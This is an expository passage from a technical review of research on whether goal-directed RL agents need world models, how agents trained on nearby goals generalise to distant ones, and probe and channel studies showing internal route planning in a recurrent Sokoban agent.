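Theorem 2 covers fully myopic agents, whose goals must all be met immediately after the first action. Even an optimal policy for such an agent places no limit on any single transition probability. The proof uses an environment where all actions have the same effects. Every policy is optimal there, whatever those effects are, so an observer cannot use an optimal policy to rule out any value for a transition probability.

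The agent still has to know which action is best for each goal. To reach the square above at the next step, the robot must know that "up" is its best choice, but it doesn't need to know whether "up" works 30 or 90 per cent of the time. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) similarly concludes that goals of depth 1 don't require accurate world modelling, and that trivial or constant policies can be enough for immediate control.

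Both results are about what an agent needs. A network trained only on immediate goals might still learn a world model even if it doesn't need one, and whether language models trained to predict the next word do so is an empirical question.

### One subgoal, many moves away

Neither theorem covers an executor told to "reach the doorway." Its goal has a depth of 1, and at that depth the formula in Theorem 1 divides by zero and gives no usable bound. Theorem 2 doesn't apply because the doorway is six moves away.

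Without a deadline, the executor needs no information about the floor. A robot that chooses among its four moves at random each time, and stays put when it hits a wall, will eventually reach the doorway with probability 1. On the 25-square floor this takes about 110 moves on average, compared with six for the shortest route. The robot is still optimal, because the goal is only to arrive eventually.

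The same is true of the goals used to prove Theorem 1. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) points out that an agent can pursue those goals optimally by moving mostly at random after the first action. The only reasoning it needs is to calculate which alternative is likelier. Cifuentes warns that the theorem might become false if agents also had to be fast. One likely reason is that the best first action would then also depend on the rest of the floor, so it would no longer isolate a single probability.

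Real executors have to be fast because their designs limit the number of attempts or steps, or reward late arrivals less. If the robot has to reach the doorway within six moves, random wandering succeeds about once in a thousand trips. If each move carries a penalty of 1, the total penalty is about 110 for wandering and 6 for the best route. Under either rule, a good policy must contain information about where the moves lead.

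How much information depends on the choices the executor faces. Suppose the move into the top gap works with probability p and otherwise leaves the robot where it is, so that getting through takes 1/p tries on average. The better route then depends on where the robot starts in the left-hand column:

| Starting square | Average moves through the top gap | Moves through the bottom gap | Top gap is better if |
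|---|---|---|---|
| Top corner | 4 + 1/p | 11 | p > 1/7 |
| Usual starting square | 5 + 1/p | 10 | p > 1/5 |
| One square lower | 6 + 1/p | 9 | p > 1/3 |

If p is 0.25, the best lookup table sends the robot to the top gap from its usual starting square and to the bottom gap from the square below. Anyone who knew the rest of the floor could tell from these two entries that p lies between 0.2 and 0.33. The table for a single subgoal with a penalty per move therefore contains part of a world model. However, it stores only the results of comparisons, not p itself.

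Nayebi proves a more general version of this difference for agents that bet on whether an event will follow a given series of actions. If all bets are at even odds, perfect betting generally shows only whether the event's probability is above or below a half. If the agent must compare the event with lotteries at many different odds, the probability can be recovered from its choices. With ten lotteries and no mistakes, the typical error is at most 0.05. The squares in the left-hand column are similar to the lotteries, because each one sets a different threshold for p.

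In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much information an optimal policy contains about its environment. They find the goals in Theorem 1 unnatural and instead consider an agent that maximises a single reward, which could be the reward for reaching one distant doorway. In an environment with N states and m actions, the optimal policy contains N log₂ m bits of information about the environment. For 22 open squares and four moves, that is 44 bits.

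The argument assumes that all possible environments are equally likely at the start. Almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy, and each of the mᴺ possible policies is optimal in an equal share of environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possible environments to 1/mᴺ of the original set. The result holds for discounted rewards, averages over time and finite deadlines.

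It holds even for a deadline of one step, provided the agent might start in any state. This is compatible with Theorem 2 because the information is about which action is best and does not determine any single transition probability. By this measure, a shorter deadline leaves the amount of information unchanged, though the information is then about the immediate result instead of the eventual arrival.

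The calculation is a limited guide to executors because it covers only policies that are exactly optimal, deterministic and without memory. It also assumes that a move could lead anywhere, whereas a robot's designers know that it can reach only neighbouring squares. The 44 bits are a small part of a full world model, since exact transition probabilities would take infinitely many bits.

### A model of the parts that matter

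Theorem 1 requires an agent to be competent at every goal up to a given depth, which few real agents are. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a memoryless agent that is not optimal cannot maintain this competence at all depths. For any failure rate δ below 1, the agent will exceed δ on some sufficiently deep goal. Theorem 1 still holds, because it fixes the depth in advance, but a researcher cannot obtain an arbitrarily accurate model from such an agent simply by setting deeper goals. The result may not apply to agents with memory, which also have an advantage on goals that involve counting past successes.

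Lu and colleagues instead test competence one transition at a time. If an agent passes, its policy must encode that transition accurately, even if it encodes little about the rest of the environment. In one comparison at depth 100, their bound on the error was 0.67 per cent, while the bound from Theorem 1 was 5.31 per cent. To run the test, the researcher needs the transition's true probability or a good estimate of it.

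They also tried this in a maze of 625 squares. The agent found near-optimal routes to a key and a door placed at transitions that had passed the test, but it often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. These agents, too, planned with an explicit model. An executor that practises the planner's usual subgoals could similarly end up with an accurate model of the usual routes and a poor one of everything else.

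In a divided system, the planner might also be the part that contains the model. Theorem 1 applies to the policy of the whole system, so it does not determine which part encodes the transition probabilities. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici et al., 2026) proves a related result for short skills such as picking up a block. An agent that can achieve the intended results of such skills across many tasks must have a partial world model. In the paper's framework, the model predicts what a whole skill does, and the low-level controllers that move the robot arm are ready-made. Such predictions are useful for choosing between skills, which is the planner's job.

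Hiding part of the floor from the executor, as in feudal learning, does not necessarily reduce what it needs to know. Cifuentes extends Theorem 1 to agents that observe only part of the state and, if δ is below a half, to agents that act partly at random. The extension to partial observation works because the goals still refer to the real state. If they refer only to what the agent observes, an agent that observes nothing useful can be optimal without knowing the environment.

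A restricted view can also create a need for memory. Nayebi considers two histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite, confident predictions. An agent that treats them alike must do badly in at least one. A robot that has passed a sign reading "top gap closed" therefore has to remember the message after the sign is out of view.

A designer may also want the executor to cope with changes to the building. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that performs well under a large set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model. For an optimal agent, the model is exact. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

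Suppose, for example, that a light above the doorway is on whenever the door is unlocked. The robot may not be able to tell from the transition probabilities whether the lock controls the light or the light controls the lock. It can reach every subgoal on the unaltered floor without knowing which, but it needs to know once someone removes the bulb. To be robust to changes like this, the robot needs a richer world model, no matter how short the sequences of subgoals are.

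### Encoding a model without planning with it

Richens and colleagues say explicitly that Theorem 1 proves only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. Two entries in the lookup table for the slippery gap together limit p to a narrow range, but the robot never calculates with p.

The recovery procedure can also miss a world model. An agent that has an accurate model but plans badly with it may not meet the theorem's condition, and then a probe might be the only way to find the model. An executor with very short goals could have such a model for reasons unrelated to its own task. In FeUdal Networks, for example, the Worker shares its input network with the Manager, which has a longer horizon.

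## Can an agent trained on nearby goals reach distant ones without a planner?

The world-model theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes an agent that is already competent at long sequences of subgoals. Training an executor only on goals a few steps away may not stop it from becoming competent at distant ones, and so may not keep it dependent on its planner. In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that acts optimally for all nearby goals also acts optimally for goals at any distance, a property they call *horizon generalisation*.

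### Distances that obey the triangle inequality

The proof concerns agents that choose their actions by distance. A *quasimetric* d(s, g) gives the distance from a state s to a goal g. It is zero if s and g are the same state and positive otherwise, and it obeys the triangle inequality for every intermediate state w:

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

So a route through w can never be shorter than the direct distance. Unlike an ordinary distance, a quasimetric can give different values in each direction. Suppose the top gap on the delivery robot's floor had a turnstile that let the robot through only from left to right. The robot would still need six moves to get from the starting square to the doorway, but it would need ten to get back.

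A quasimetric policy chooses the action that leaves the shortest distance to the goal. It works like the distance follower on the robot's floor, except that it accepts any goal and a network usually computes the distances.

If a waypoint w lies on a shortest route from s to g, the two sides of the inequality are equal. Any action that is best for reaching w is then also best for reaching g, so the policy can take the same action for both:

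π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w)

Myers and colleagues call this *planning invariance*. A planner that gives such a policy waypoints on the way to the goal makes no difference to its actions. (Where several actions are equally good, the policy also has to break ties consistently.)

### From three squares to six to twelve

Suppose the robot is in a corridor of 13 squares, numbered 0 to 12. Its policy is planning invariant, and it has practised every trip of up to c = 3 squares, in both directions and from every square, until its moves are optimal.

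If the robot starts on square 0 with square 6 as its goal, the shortest route passes through square 3. The robot has learned from practice to move right when its goal is square 3, so by planning invariance it also moves right when its goal is square 6. The same argument works on square 1 with square 4 as the waypoint, and on square 2 with square 5. On square 3, the goal is 3 squares away, which is within the practised range. The argument covers every trip of 4, 5 or 6 squares, so the policy is optimal up to a distance of 6.

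If the goal is now square 12, the robot again moves right, because square 6 lies on the shortest route and the policy is optimal for goals up to 6 squares away. The policy is therefore optimal for goals up to 12 squares away, which covers the whole corridor. Each round of the argument doubles the range, so in a longer corridor ten rounds would extend it from 3 squares to 3,072.

These rounds are steps in a proof about the robot's policy, and the robot does not carry them out. On each square, it only compares the distance that would remain after moving left with the distance that would remain after moving right.

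Without planning invariance, a policy that is optimal on short trips isn't guaranteed to succeed on long ones. For example, a policy might move towards any goal within 3 squares and away from any goal beyond that. It would do perfectly on every practised trip but never complete a longer one. Myers and colleagues construct a similar policy, which is optimal up to some distance and wrong one step further out.

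### What the proof assumes

The most demanding assumption is that short-range skill covers the whole state space. If the robot has never practised on squares 7 and 8, it may fail there, and every trip from square 0 to square 12 has to cross them. Horizon generalisation concerns new pairs of familiar states, such as a start and a goal that never occurred together in training. Myers and colleagues exclude entirely unfamiliar states from the theory.

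The distances must also be right at long range, which the triangle inequality alone does not ensure. Suppose a table gives the correct distance for squares up to 3 apart and gives 3 for every pair further apart. This table obeys the triangle inequality. But if a robot is on square 0 and its goal is square 12, the table lists every nearby square as 3 away from the goal, so the robot has no reason to move right. The theorem excludes such tables because its policy follows the distances that the best possible policy would achieve. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that their result is trivial from one perspective, since it applies the familiar principle that any part of a shortest route is itself a shortest route. Whether a network can learn correct long-range distances from short trips is an empirical question.

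Real policies also make mistakes, and these build up with distance. Myers and colleagues model this with a factor η, the share of its success rate that an agent keeps each time the distance doubles. If the agent always succeeds within its practised range and η stays constant, its success rate falls as follows:

| η | 8 times the practised range | About 1,000 times the practised range |
|---|---|---|
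| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 51% | 11% |

They add up the success rates over all distances to get the agent's *reach*, in units of the practised range. An agent that never succeeds beyond that range has a reach of 1, and one with η = 0.1 has a reach of 1.125. Once η is 0.5 or more, the reach is infinite, but the success rate can still fall towards zero if it falls slowly enough for the sum to grow without limit.

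A planner's waypoints may be slightly off the shortest route. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends planning invariance to this case. If the distances vary smoothly enough, a waypoint nearly on the route changes the policy's output by only a limited amount.

### How far trained agents get

Myers and colleagues first tested the idea in a small maze, using 3,000 random trips of 50 steps each. Only 14 per cent of start-goal pairs had any recorded trip between them. They estimated distances from these trips, then applied an operation called *path relaxation* until the distances stopped changing:

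d(s, g) ← min over w of [d(s, w) + d(w, g)]

Path relaxation replaces each distance with the shortest total distance through any waypoint, much as Dijkstra's algorithm does to find shortest paths. A policy that followed the relaxed distances was almost as successful on distant goals as on near ones, and giving it waypoints from a planner did not improve it. The relaxation was background planning, since it ended before the agent made its first move.

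Neural networks were further from the ideal. In the same maze, η was about 0.8 for a method designed to exploit the triangle inequality and about 0.5 for methods that used straight-line distance between learned representations. The trained methods that gained least from a planner also tended to generalise best to distant goals. A random policy was the exception, because it ignores its goal and is therefore perfectly planning invariant, but is poor at reaching even nearby goals.

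Myers and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot, called the ant, on goals up to 10 metres away. Some methods kept part of their success rate on more distant goals, but none generalised perfectly.

Using a quasimetric network does not guarantee good results, because training still has to find the right distances. In one pair of test environments, *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) reports success rates of 97 and 83 per cent for its own quasimetric method, compared with 1 and 0 per cent for QRL, an earlier one.

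### Deeper networks

Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) instead made the networks much deeper in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*. Networks in this field usually have two to five layers. Wang and colleagues compared networks of 4 to 64 layers and went up to 1,024 on the hardest tasks.

They used *contrastive reinforcement learning*, which needs no demonstrations and no reward designed for the task. One network turns a state and action into a point in an abstract space, and a second does the same for a goal. Training pulls the two points together if the agent reached the goal state later on the same trip, and pushes them apart if the goal comes from a different trip. The distance between the points indicates how readily the action leads to the goal. A third network, the policy, learns to choose actions whose points lie close to the goal's.

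To test whether such an agent could reach goals beyond its training range, Wang and colleagues put the ant in a U-shaped maze. They trained it only on starts and goals at most 3 units apart, then tested it on more distant goals on the other side of the wall. With 4 layers, the ant reached only the easiest of these goals, 4 units from the start. With 16 layers it had moderate success, and with 64 it did best and sometimes reached the hardest goal. Wang and colleagues cautiously call this "some degree of stitching". The maze spans 6 units, so the range roughly doubled, which corresponds to a single round of the induction.

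Depth also helped when they did not restrict the training distance. The scores below count how many of 1,000 time steps the agent spent near its goal:

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ant in the U4 maze | 11 | 286 |
| Ant in the big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid reaching a goal | 13 | 649 |
| Robot arm pushing an object (easy version) | 308 | 762 |

Maps of the learned values suggest one reason for the difference. In the U4 maze, the ant must first move away from the goal to get round a wall. The 4-layer network seems to use straight-line distance and assigns high values near the start, even though the wall is in the way. The 64-layer network's values are highest at the goal and decline gradually along the inside of the maze, so they follow the route the ant has to walk. On the delivery robot's floor, the 4-layer network would send the robot into the wall, while the 64-layer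 network would send it through a gap.

Performance often jumped at a particular network depth instead of rising steadily. The jump came at 8 layers in the big ant maze and at 64 in a U-shaped maze for a simulated humanoid. A humanoid controlled by a 4-layer network fell or threw itself towards its goal, while one with a 16-layer network walked upright. In the U-shaped maze, a humanoid with a 256-layer network learned to vault over the wall. These jumps make it hard to predict a larger executor's abilities from those of a small one.

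The improvement could have come from better exploration instead of better use of the data, so Wang and colleagues separated the two. One network, the collector, explored and recorded its experience, while a deep and a shallow learner trained on the same recordings. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did poorly when the collector was shallow and explored less of the environment. A deeper learner could not make up for the missing experience, which fits the assumption that short-range skill must cover the whole state space.

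Depth did not help every kind of agent. When contrastive agents learned offline, from a fixed set of recordings, increasing depth from 4 to 64 layers sharply reduced performance in two of three environments and improved it slightly in the third. Temporal-difference methods, which correct each value using the value of the next state, gained nothing beyond 4 layers, and QRL did not benefit from depth either. A quasimetric version of the contrastive agent improved with depth on some tasks but performed poorly in one of the larger ant mazes.

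### Joining separate experiences

*Stitching* means combining parts of different experiences into a trip that never occurred in training. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki et al., 2025) distinguishes two forms. In *exact stitching*, one recorded trip goes from the start to a waypoint and another goes from that waypoint to the goal. In *generalised stitching*, the trips share no waypoint, so the agent has to treat different states as similar enough to connect the trips.

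They tested both on a grid where an agent picks up boxes and carries them to targets. For exact stitching, the agent practised moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of the grid, then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter in the test. A temporal-difference method succeeded almost every time with one box, but it did worse as the number of boxes grew and never succeeded with four.

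Many of these failures began when the agent carried one box towards the opposite quarter too early. This left the boxes in an arrangement that had never occurred in training, and the agent's short-range skill did not extend to it. With several objects, even a plan made entirely of familiar steps can pass through unfamiliar states. The number of arrangements grows so quickly with the number of objects that training on all of them soon becomes impractical.

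In the generalised stitching test, the agent practised with one of three boxes already in place and then had to move all three. It could do this without entering any unfamiliar state. Most methods did nearly as well as in training, including Monte Carlo methods, which learn from the outcomes of whole trips and have no explicit mechanism for joining them. Using a larger network narrowed the remaining gap more than changing the learning method did.

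Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that larger networks also helped temporal-difference methods, but Wang and colleagues found no such benefit. The difference may arise because the grid has only six actions and its agents have no separate policy network. Quasimetric distances made results on the grid worse. Bortkiewicz and colleagues suggest this is because every trip on the grid is equally long in both directions, so a network that allows for asymmetry has no advantage.

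Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, apply stitching to much longer tasks. They take a state from later in a recorded trip as a waypoint and train the network so that

distance to the goal ≈ time taken to reach the waypoint + distance from the waypoint to the goal

Because the waypoint can be many steps away, information about distant goals spreads faster than it would one step at a time. In one humanoid maze, the method succeeded 26.5 per cent of the time, but it never succeeded when every waypoint was one step away. The trained system has a single policy and no planner.

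In one test, Zheng and colleagues trained simulated ants on recorded trips of only 4 metres, then tested them in mazes of increasing size. Their method was the only one of the four compared that ever succeeded in the largest maze, which can take 4,000 steps to cross, and one of the other three methods had a planner.

They also tested the method on a physical robot arm. Each training recording showed a single task, such as putting a banana on a plate. In the test, the arm received one picture of the finished scene and had to move up to four objects in sequence. The method still made relatively good progress as the number of objects increased, while two rival methods declined. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) cautions that this approach needs stronger assumptions about the structure of the task than ordinary temporal-difference learning, and that it can perform worse if those assumptions are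 wrong.

### Moving the planner's work into training

A designer can also remove the planner deliberately. In *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, Zhou and Kao (2025) began with HIQL, which pairs a planner that proposes subgoals with an executor that learns to reach states a few steps ahead. They wanted to know why HIQL did so much better than a single policy.

One known reason is that a single move makes little difference to the estimated value of a distant goal, so errors in the estimates can hide which move is best. Zhou and Kao trained a single policy that used the planner's subgoals only to judge moves during training. In a large ant maze it succeeded 55 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for a basic method and 90 per cent for HIQL. They traced the remaining gap with HIQL to the training data, in which a recorded move is more likely to be a good one for reaching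 a state that came shortly afterwards than for reaching a distant goal.

Their own method, SAW, uses both advantages in three stages:

1. It learns how valuable each state is for reaching each goal.
2. It trains a short-range policy on goals a few steps ahead in the recordings.
3. It trains a final policy on goals at all distances. For each distant goal, it takes a waypoint from a recorded trip and trains the final policy to act as the short-range policy would act for that waypoint. Waypoints that bring the agent closer to the goal count for more.

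After training, only the final policy runs. In a humanoid maze that takes up to 3,000 steps, the policy succeeded 35 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for HIQL. This is cached planning, because the policy behaves as though a planner had given it waypoints, even though none exist when it acts. The policy also trained on distant goals, so the result is not evidence of horizon generalisation.

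Training a policy on distant goals can make it worse at reaching nearby ones. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, gave trained policies a perfect planner that always supplied subgoals at a fixed, short distance. Policies that had trained on more distant goals were worse at reaching these subgoals. The effect was severe for policies trained to imitate recorded behaviour and milder for those trained with reinforcement learning.

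They explain the result by how well a goal predicts the next action. A robot can move three objects in six orders, all of which end in the same arrangement. A picture of that arrangement is therefore little help in choosing which object to move first, and a policy trained on many such pictures learns to rely less on its goal.

A designer who keeps the planner therefore has a practical reason to train the executor only on short distances. But that executor also works well for training a policy that replaces both the planner and the executor. Zhou and colleagues trained such a policy to match both the short-range policy's actions and how those actions respond to changes in the state. In a giant ant maze, this raised SAW's success rate from 73 to 87 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for HIQL. On a task with three cubes it rose from 4 to 30 per cent, but with four cubes it reached only 3 per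 cent.

Planners still help in some settings. *MSPR* (2026) compares methods on recordings so short that none of them reaches the test goal. When agents received exact state measurements, HIQL averaged 87 per cent and the best method without a planner averaged 61 per cent. The comparison does not include Zheng and colleagues' method. In their own experiments, it did better than HIQL on most tasks, but HIQL did better when a robot arm had to work from camera images.

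### Longer range without search

These results show that training an executor only on nearby goals does not reliably keep it dependent on its planner, but not that any of the agents searches. The tests change the start and the goal but not the walls, so a distance follower with accurate stored distances would pass all of them. It would still fail if a gap in the walls were closed, however far its range had grown.

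The value maps fit this explanation. A network whose values follow the shape of a maze has learned how far each place is from the goal, and it could have stored those distances during training. A 64-layer network can perform many successive steps of computation before each action, and it could use them to compare routes. But a larger network can also store more accurate distances, so better scores don't show whether it is comparing routes or using stored distances. Myers and colleagues suggest that some networks may learn to approximate a planner internally, but leave open how best to train a network to do so.

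An executor that can reach distant goals using stored distances weakens the division of labour between planner and executor, even if it does not plan internally. If the delivery robot can reach the parcel room when given only that goal, the planner no longer has to issue "reach the doorway" and "reach the lift". The overseer then has no list of subgoals to inspect, and may find no plan inside the executor either.

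## Do agents trained without a planner learn to look ahead?

An agent is much less likely to succeed at the puzzle game Sokoban by relying on stored distances, because every level has a new layout. Researchers have analyzed one Sokoban agent in unusual detail. Its designers gave it no planner, model of the game or search algorithm, yet it forms routes internally, revises them and acts on the result.

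### One wrong push

In Sokoban, an agent walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. It can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so a box in a corner is permanently stuck, and a box against a wall can only slide along that wall. The usual training levels have four boxes and four targets on an 8-by-8 floor.

The level below simplifies a trap that Bush and colleagues built into some of their tests. A is the agent, B is a box, T is a target and # is a wall.

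```
#  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #
#  .  .  #  #  #  #  #  #
#  A  B  T  .  .  B  T  #
#  .  .  #  #  #  #  #  #
#  .  .  #  #  #  #  #  #
#  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #
```

A single push to the right puts the first box on a target but blocks the corridor, so the agent can never reach the second box. To solve the level, the agent has to push the first box down instead, walk into the corridor, push the second box onto the far target, and come back for the first one. The solution takes 19 moves.

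Bush and colleagues' agent received a reward of 1 for each box it put on a target, 10 for finishing a level and -0.01 for each move, with a discount factor of 0.97. The quick push therefore gives a return below 1, and the full solution gives about 7. Training favours an agent that avoids the trap, but the rewards don't specify how to do so.

### An agent with time to compute

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the agent, called the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). It is a recurrent network, so it carries a memory from one move to the next, and the memory has the same layout as the board. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for every square. A layer updates the numbers at a square by combining them with those at neighbouring squares and with a summary of the whole board.

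The three layers run in order three times before each move, and each pass through them is called a *tick*. The last layer's output feeds back into the first layer at the next tick, so a computation can continue through many ticks and across several moves. After the third tick, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the return. Training is model-free and adjusts the whole network using only rewards.

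Guez and colleagues compared the DRC with other networks on levels that none of them had seen before:

| Network | Levels solved after a billion training steps |
|---|---|
| DRC | 99% |
| Deep network without memory (ResNet) | 96% |
| Simpler network without memory (CNN) | 92% |
| Network that simulates possible futures (I2A) | 84% |
| Recurrent network whose memory is not laid out as a grid | 74% |
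| Network modelled on a planning algorithm (VIN) | 56% |

The I2A and VIN networks have planning built into their structure, and both did worse than general-purpose networks. The DRC also performed well on levels unlike those in its training. When the number of boxes rose from four to seven, its success rate fell by only 3.5 per cent, compared with a 34 per cent fall reported for I2A in earlier work.

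The most suggestive evidence of looking ahead came when Guez and colleagues forced trained agents to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The DRC then solved about 5 per cent more medium-difficulty levels, but the recurrent network without a grid-shaped memory did not improve.

This evidence is behavioural, and Guez and colleagues define planning by behaviour. They ask whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that has learned to copy a planner almost perfectly.

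### A plan made of arrows

Bush and colleagues looked for the mechanism behind this behaviour in three steps, starting with probes. For every square on the board, one probe predicts whether the agent will step onto the square again and from which direction. Another predicts whether the agent will push a box off the square and which way the box will go. Each probe outputs up, down, left, right or never. The probes are small, and the smallest reads only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for that square.

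"Never" is the right answer for most squares, so a probe that always gave it would be highly accurate but useless. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses and reaches 1 for perfect predictions. These are the scores for the four directions, using the final layer for the agent's steps and the middle layer for the boxes:

| What the probe reads | Agent's steps | Box pushes |
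|---|---|---|
| Activations at the square | 0.80–0.84 | 0.91–0.93 |
| Raw observation of the square | 0–0.23 | 0–0.31 |
| Activations at the square and its neighbours | 0.87 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Raw observation of the square and its neighbours | 0.33–0.35 | 0.40–0.42 |

The raw observation poorly predicts what will happen on a square, so the network must have computed most of this information. Probes on activations barely improve when they also cover the neighbouring squares, which suggests that the network stores its prediction for each square at that square.

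Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a list of moves, such as "left, left, up". They trained much larger probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps later, but these did only slightly better than probes on the raw observation. The network seems to store its plan as a map marked with directions of movement.

### Watching the arrows change

The second step was to draw the decoded arrows after each tick. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once, until they met. This method, called bidirectional search, suits Sokoban because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start.

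Some routes later changed. In one level, the first arrows led down a short corridor, where the box would have cut the agent off from another box and its target. Within a few ticks, the arrows switched to a longer route. In other levels, the arrows first led from two boxes to the same target, then one route changed to end at a free target. These are selected examples from levels that Bush and colleagues designed by hand, so they don't show how often such corrections happen.

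When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route in the middle of a game, the arrows formed a detour. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows switched to it in only three of the five examples they present. The researchers suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching for better ones.

The best evidence for a gradual search comes from levels with the corridor trap. Bush and colleagues varied the length of the corridor and the number of extra steps the agent had before it could move. With a corridor of 2 squares, the agent solved at least half of the levels without extra steps. It needed two extra steps for corridors of 10 squares and three for corridors of 14. One would expect this if a route has to grow back from the far end of the corridor before it can affect the first push.

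### Editing the arrows

In the third step, Bush and colleagues tested whether the arrows affect the agent's behaviour. Each answer a probe can give corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, so they could add the direction for "never" or "up" at a chosen square. They made 200 levels with a short and a long path to the boxes. The agent normally took the short one. They added "never" to the squares on the short path and an arrow at the start of the long path.

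After this edit, the agent took the long path and solved the level in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer. Edits of similar size made with untrained probes succeeded in 28 to 34 per cent. In another 200 levels, Bush and colleagues tried to make the agent push a box along an unnecessarily long route. This worked in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for the untrained probes. In the examples they show, arrows on unedited squares also changed to fit the new route.

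An edit could also make the agent play better. Without extra time, the agent failed all 200 levels in a set with the corridor trap. Bush and colleagues then added an arrow at the corridor's entrance, indicating that the agent would later step inside. When made at the right layer, this edit often led the agent to push the first box out of the way and solve the level. Given more time, a search backwards from the far end would have placed the same arrow there.

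### Does the network compare routes?

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained their own DRC and studied it on hard levels from the standard collection. Their probes predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Editing a box's arrow to point in one chosen direction had the intended effect 49 per cent of the time. The rate was 83 per cent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. Edits that would have pushed a box into a dead end often failed.

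They also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in circles before it makes an irreversible push, even though every step reduces its reward. They call this *pacing*. The decoded plan changed 60 per cent faster during these circles than at other times. When they retrained the agent with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty, it stood still for part of the time it would have spent circling, and the total delay stayed the same. Pacing therefore seems to provide the extra computation that Guez and colleagues had imposed.

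However, Taufeeque and colleagues doubted that the network searches in the strict sense of generating several plans, scoring them and choosing the best. They found no evidence that it stores a value for each plan. The benefit of extra time also didn't depend on how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine to solve a level. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network uses rules of thumb to improve a single plan.

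In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later study of the same network, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) give a reason to revise that conclusion. They traced the plan to individual *channels*. Each of the network's three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the board, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across all the squares, so the network has 96 channels. High activity in a "push right" channel at some square means that a box on that square will go right. They inspected every channel and found 59 that hold parts of the plan, which they called *path channels*.

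To check the labels, the researchers erased the information that selected channels carried over from the previous move. Erasing all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 58 per cent. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41 per cent, while erasing the 37 other channels reduced it by 11 per cent.

### How the weights build a route

Suppose a box stands on square 0 of a corridor and its target is square 6. The box needs a push to the right on every square from 0 to 5. In an idealised version of the process that Taufeeque and colleagues describe, the picture of the board first activates the "push right" channel on square 0, where the box stands, and on square 5, beside the target.

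Sets of weights called *plan extension kernels* then extend the route from both ends. One kernel copies activity one square to the right, and another copies it one square to the left. After one round, squares 0, 1, 4 and 5 are active. After two rounds, the route is complete. A route that grew only from the box would need five rounds. Negative signals at walls and targets stop the route from extending too far.

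These kernels contain part of a world model, because their weights encode which square each push leads to. Other kernels make routes turn by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. These turning kernels are weaker than the kernels for straight lines, so a route usually turns only when it can't continue straight.

The same kernels also remove bad branches. In one large level, a route growing back from the target went straight at a fork and eventually hit a wall. The wall produced negative activity, which spread back along the branch to the fork. The branch faded, and a route in the other direction grew and reached the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the activity at the wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

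They repeated this test on suitable cases from 512 levels. It stopped the branch from fading in 85 per cent of cases in the channels that hold pushes more than about ten moves away, and in 49 per cent in the channels for nearer pushes. They point out that negative activity in the nearer-push channels also has other functions, which may explain the lower figure.

One of these functions is to choose between routes. Channels for different directions inhibit one another at the same square, so a small advantage for one direction grows until the others switch off. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes for a box. Both routes were active at first, and then one suppressed the other. When they removed the inhibiting connections, both routes remained active.

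The channels for distant pushes do not compete in this way. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, these channels can store the second push until the first has happened. The plan can therefore include steps that would conflict if the network had to represent them all as immediate.

Editing the channels controlled the agent better than editing the probes did. Changing the box channels redirected the next action as intended in 86 per cent of cases, compared with 83 per cent for the earlier box probe. Changing the channels that represent the agent's own steps worked in 53 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent for the corresponding probe. The network also has channels that extract the next move from the plan, and editing those worked at least 99 per cent of the time.

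### A loose kind of evaluation

This mechanism creates the competition between routes that the 2024 study had failed to find. Shorter routes usually win because they connect to the target sooner, not because the network predicts more reward for them. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by starting the network with two partial routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each ending two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route, which reached the target with stronger activity.

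The network forms alternative routes, rejects those that would run into walls and acts on the one that remains. Unlike a textbook search algorithm, it does not score every plan and take the best. This meets Bush and colleagues' three conditions for planning if evaluating a plan can mean checking only whether it works, not how efficient it is.

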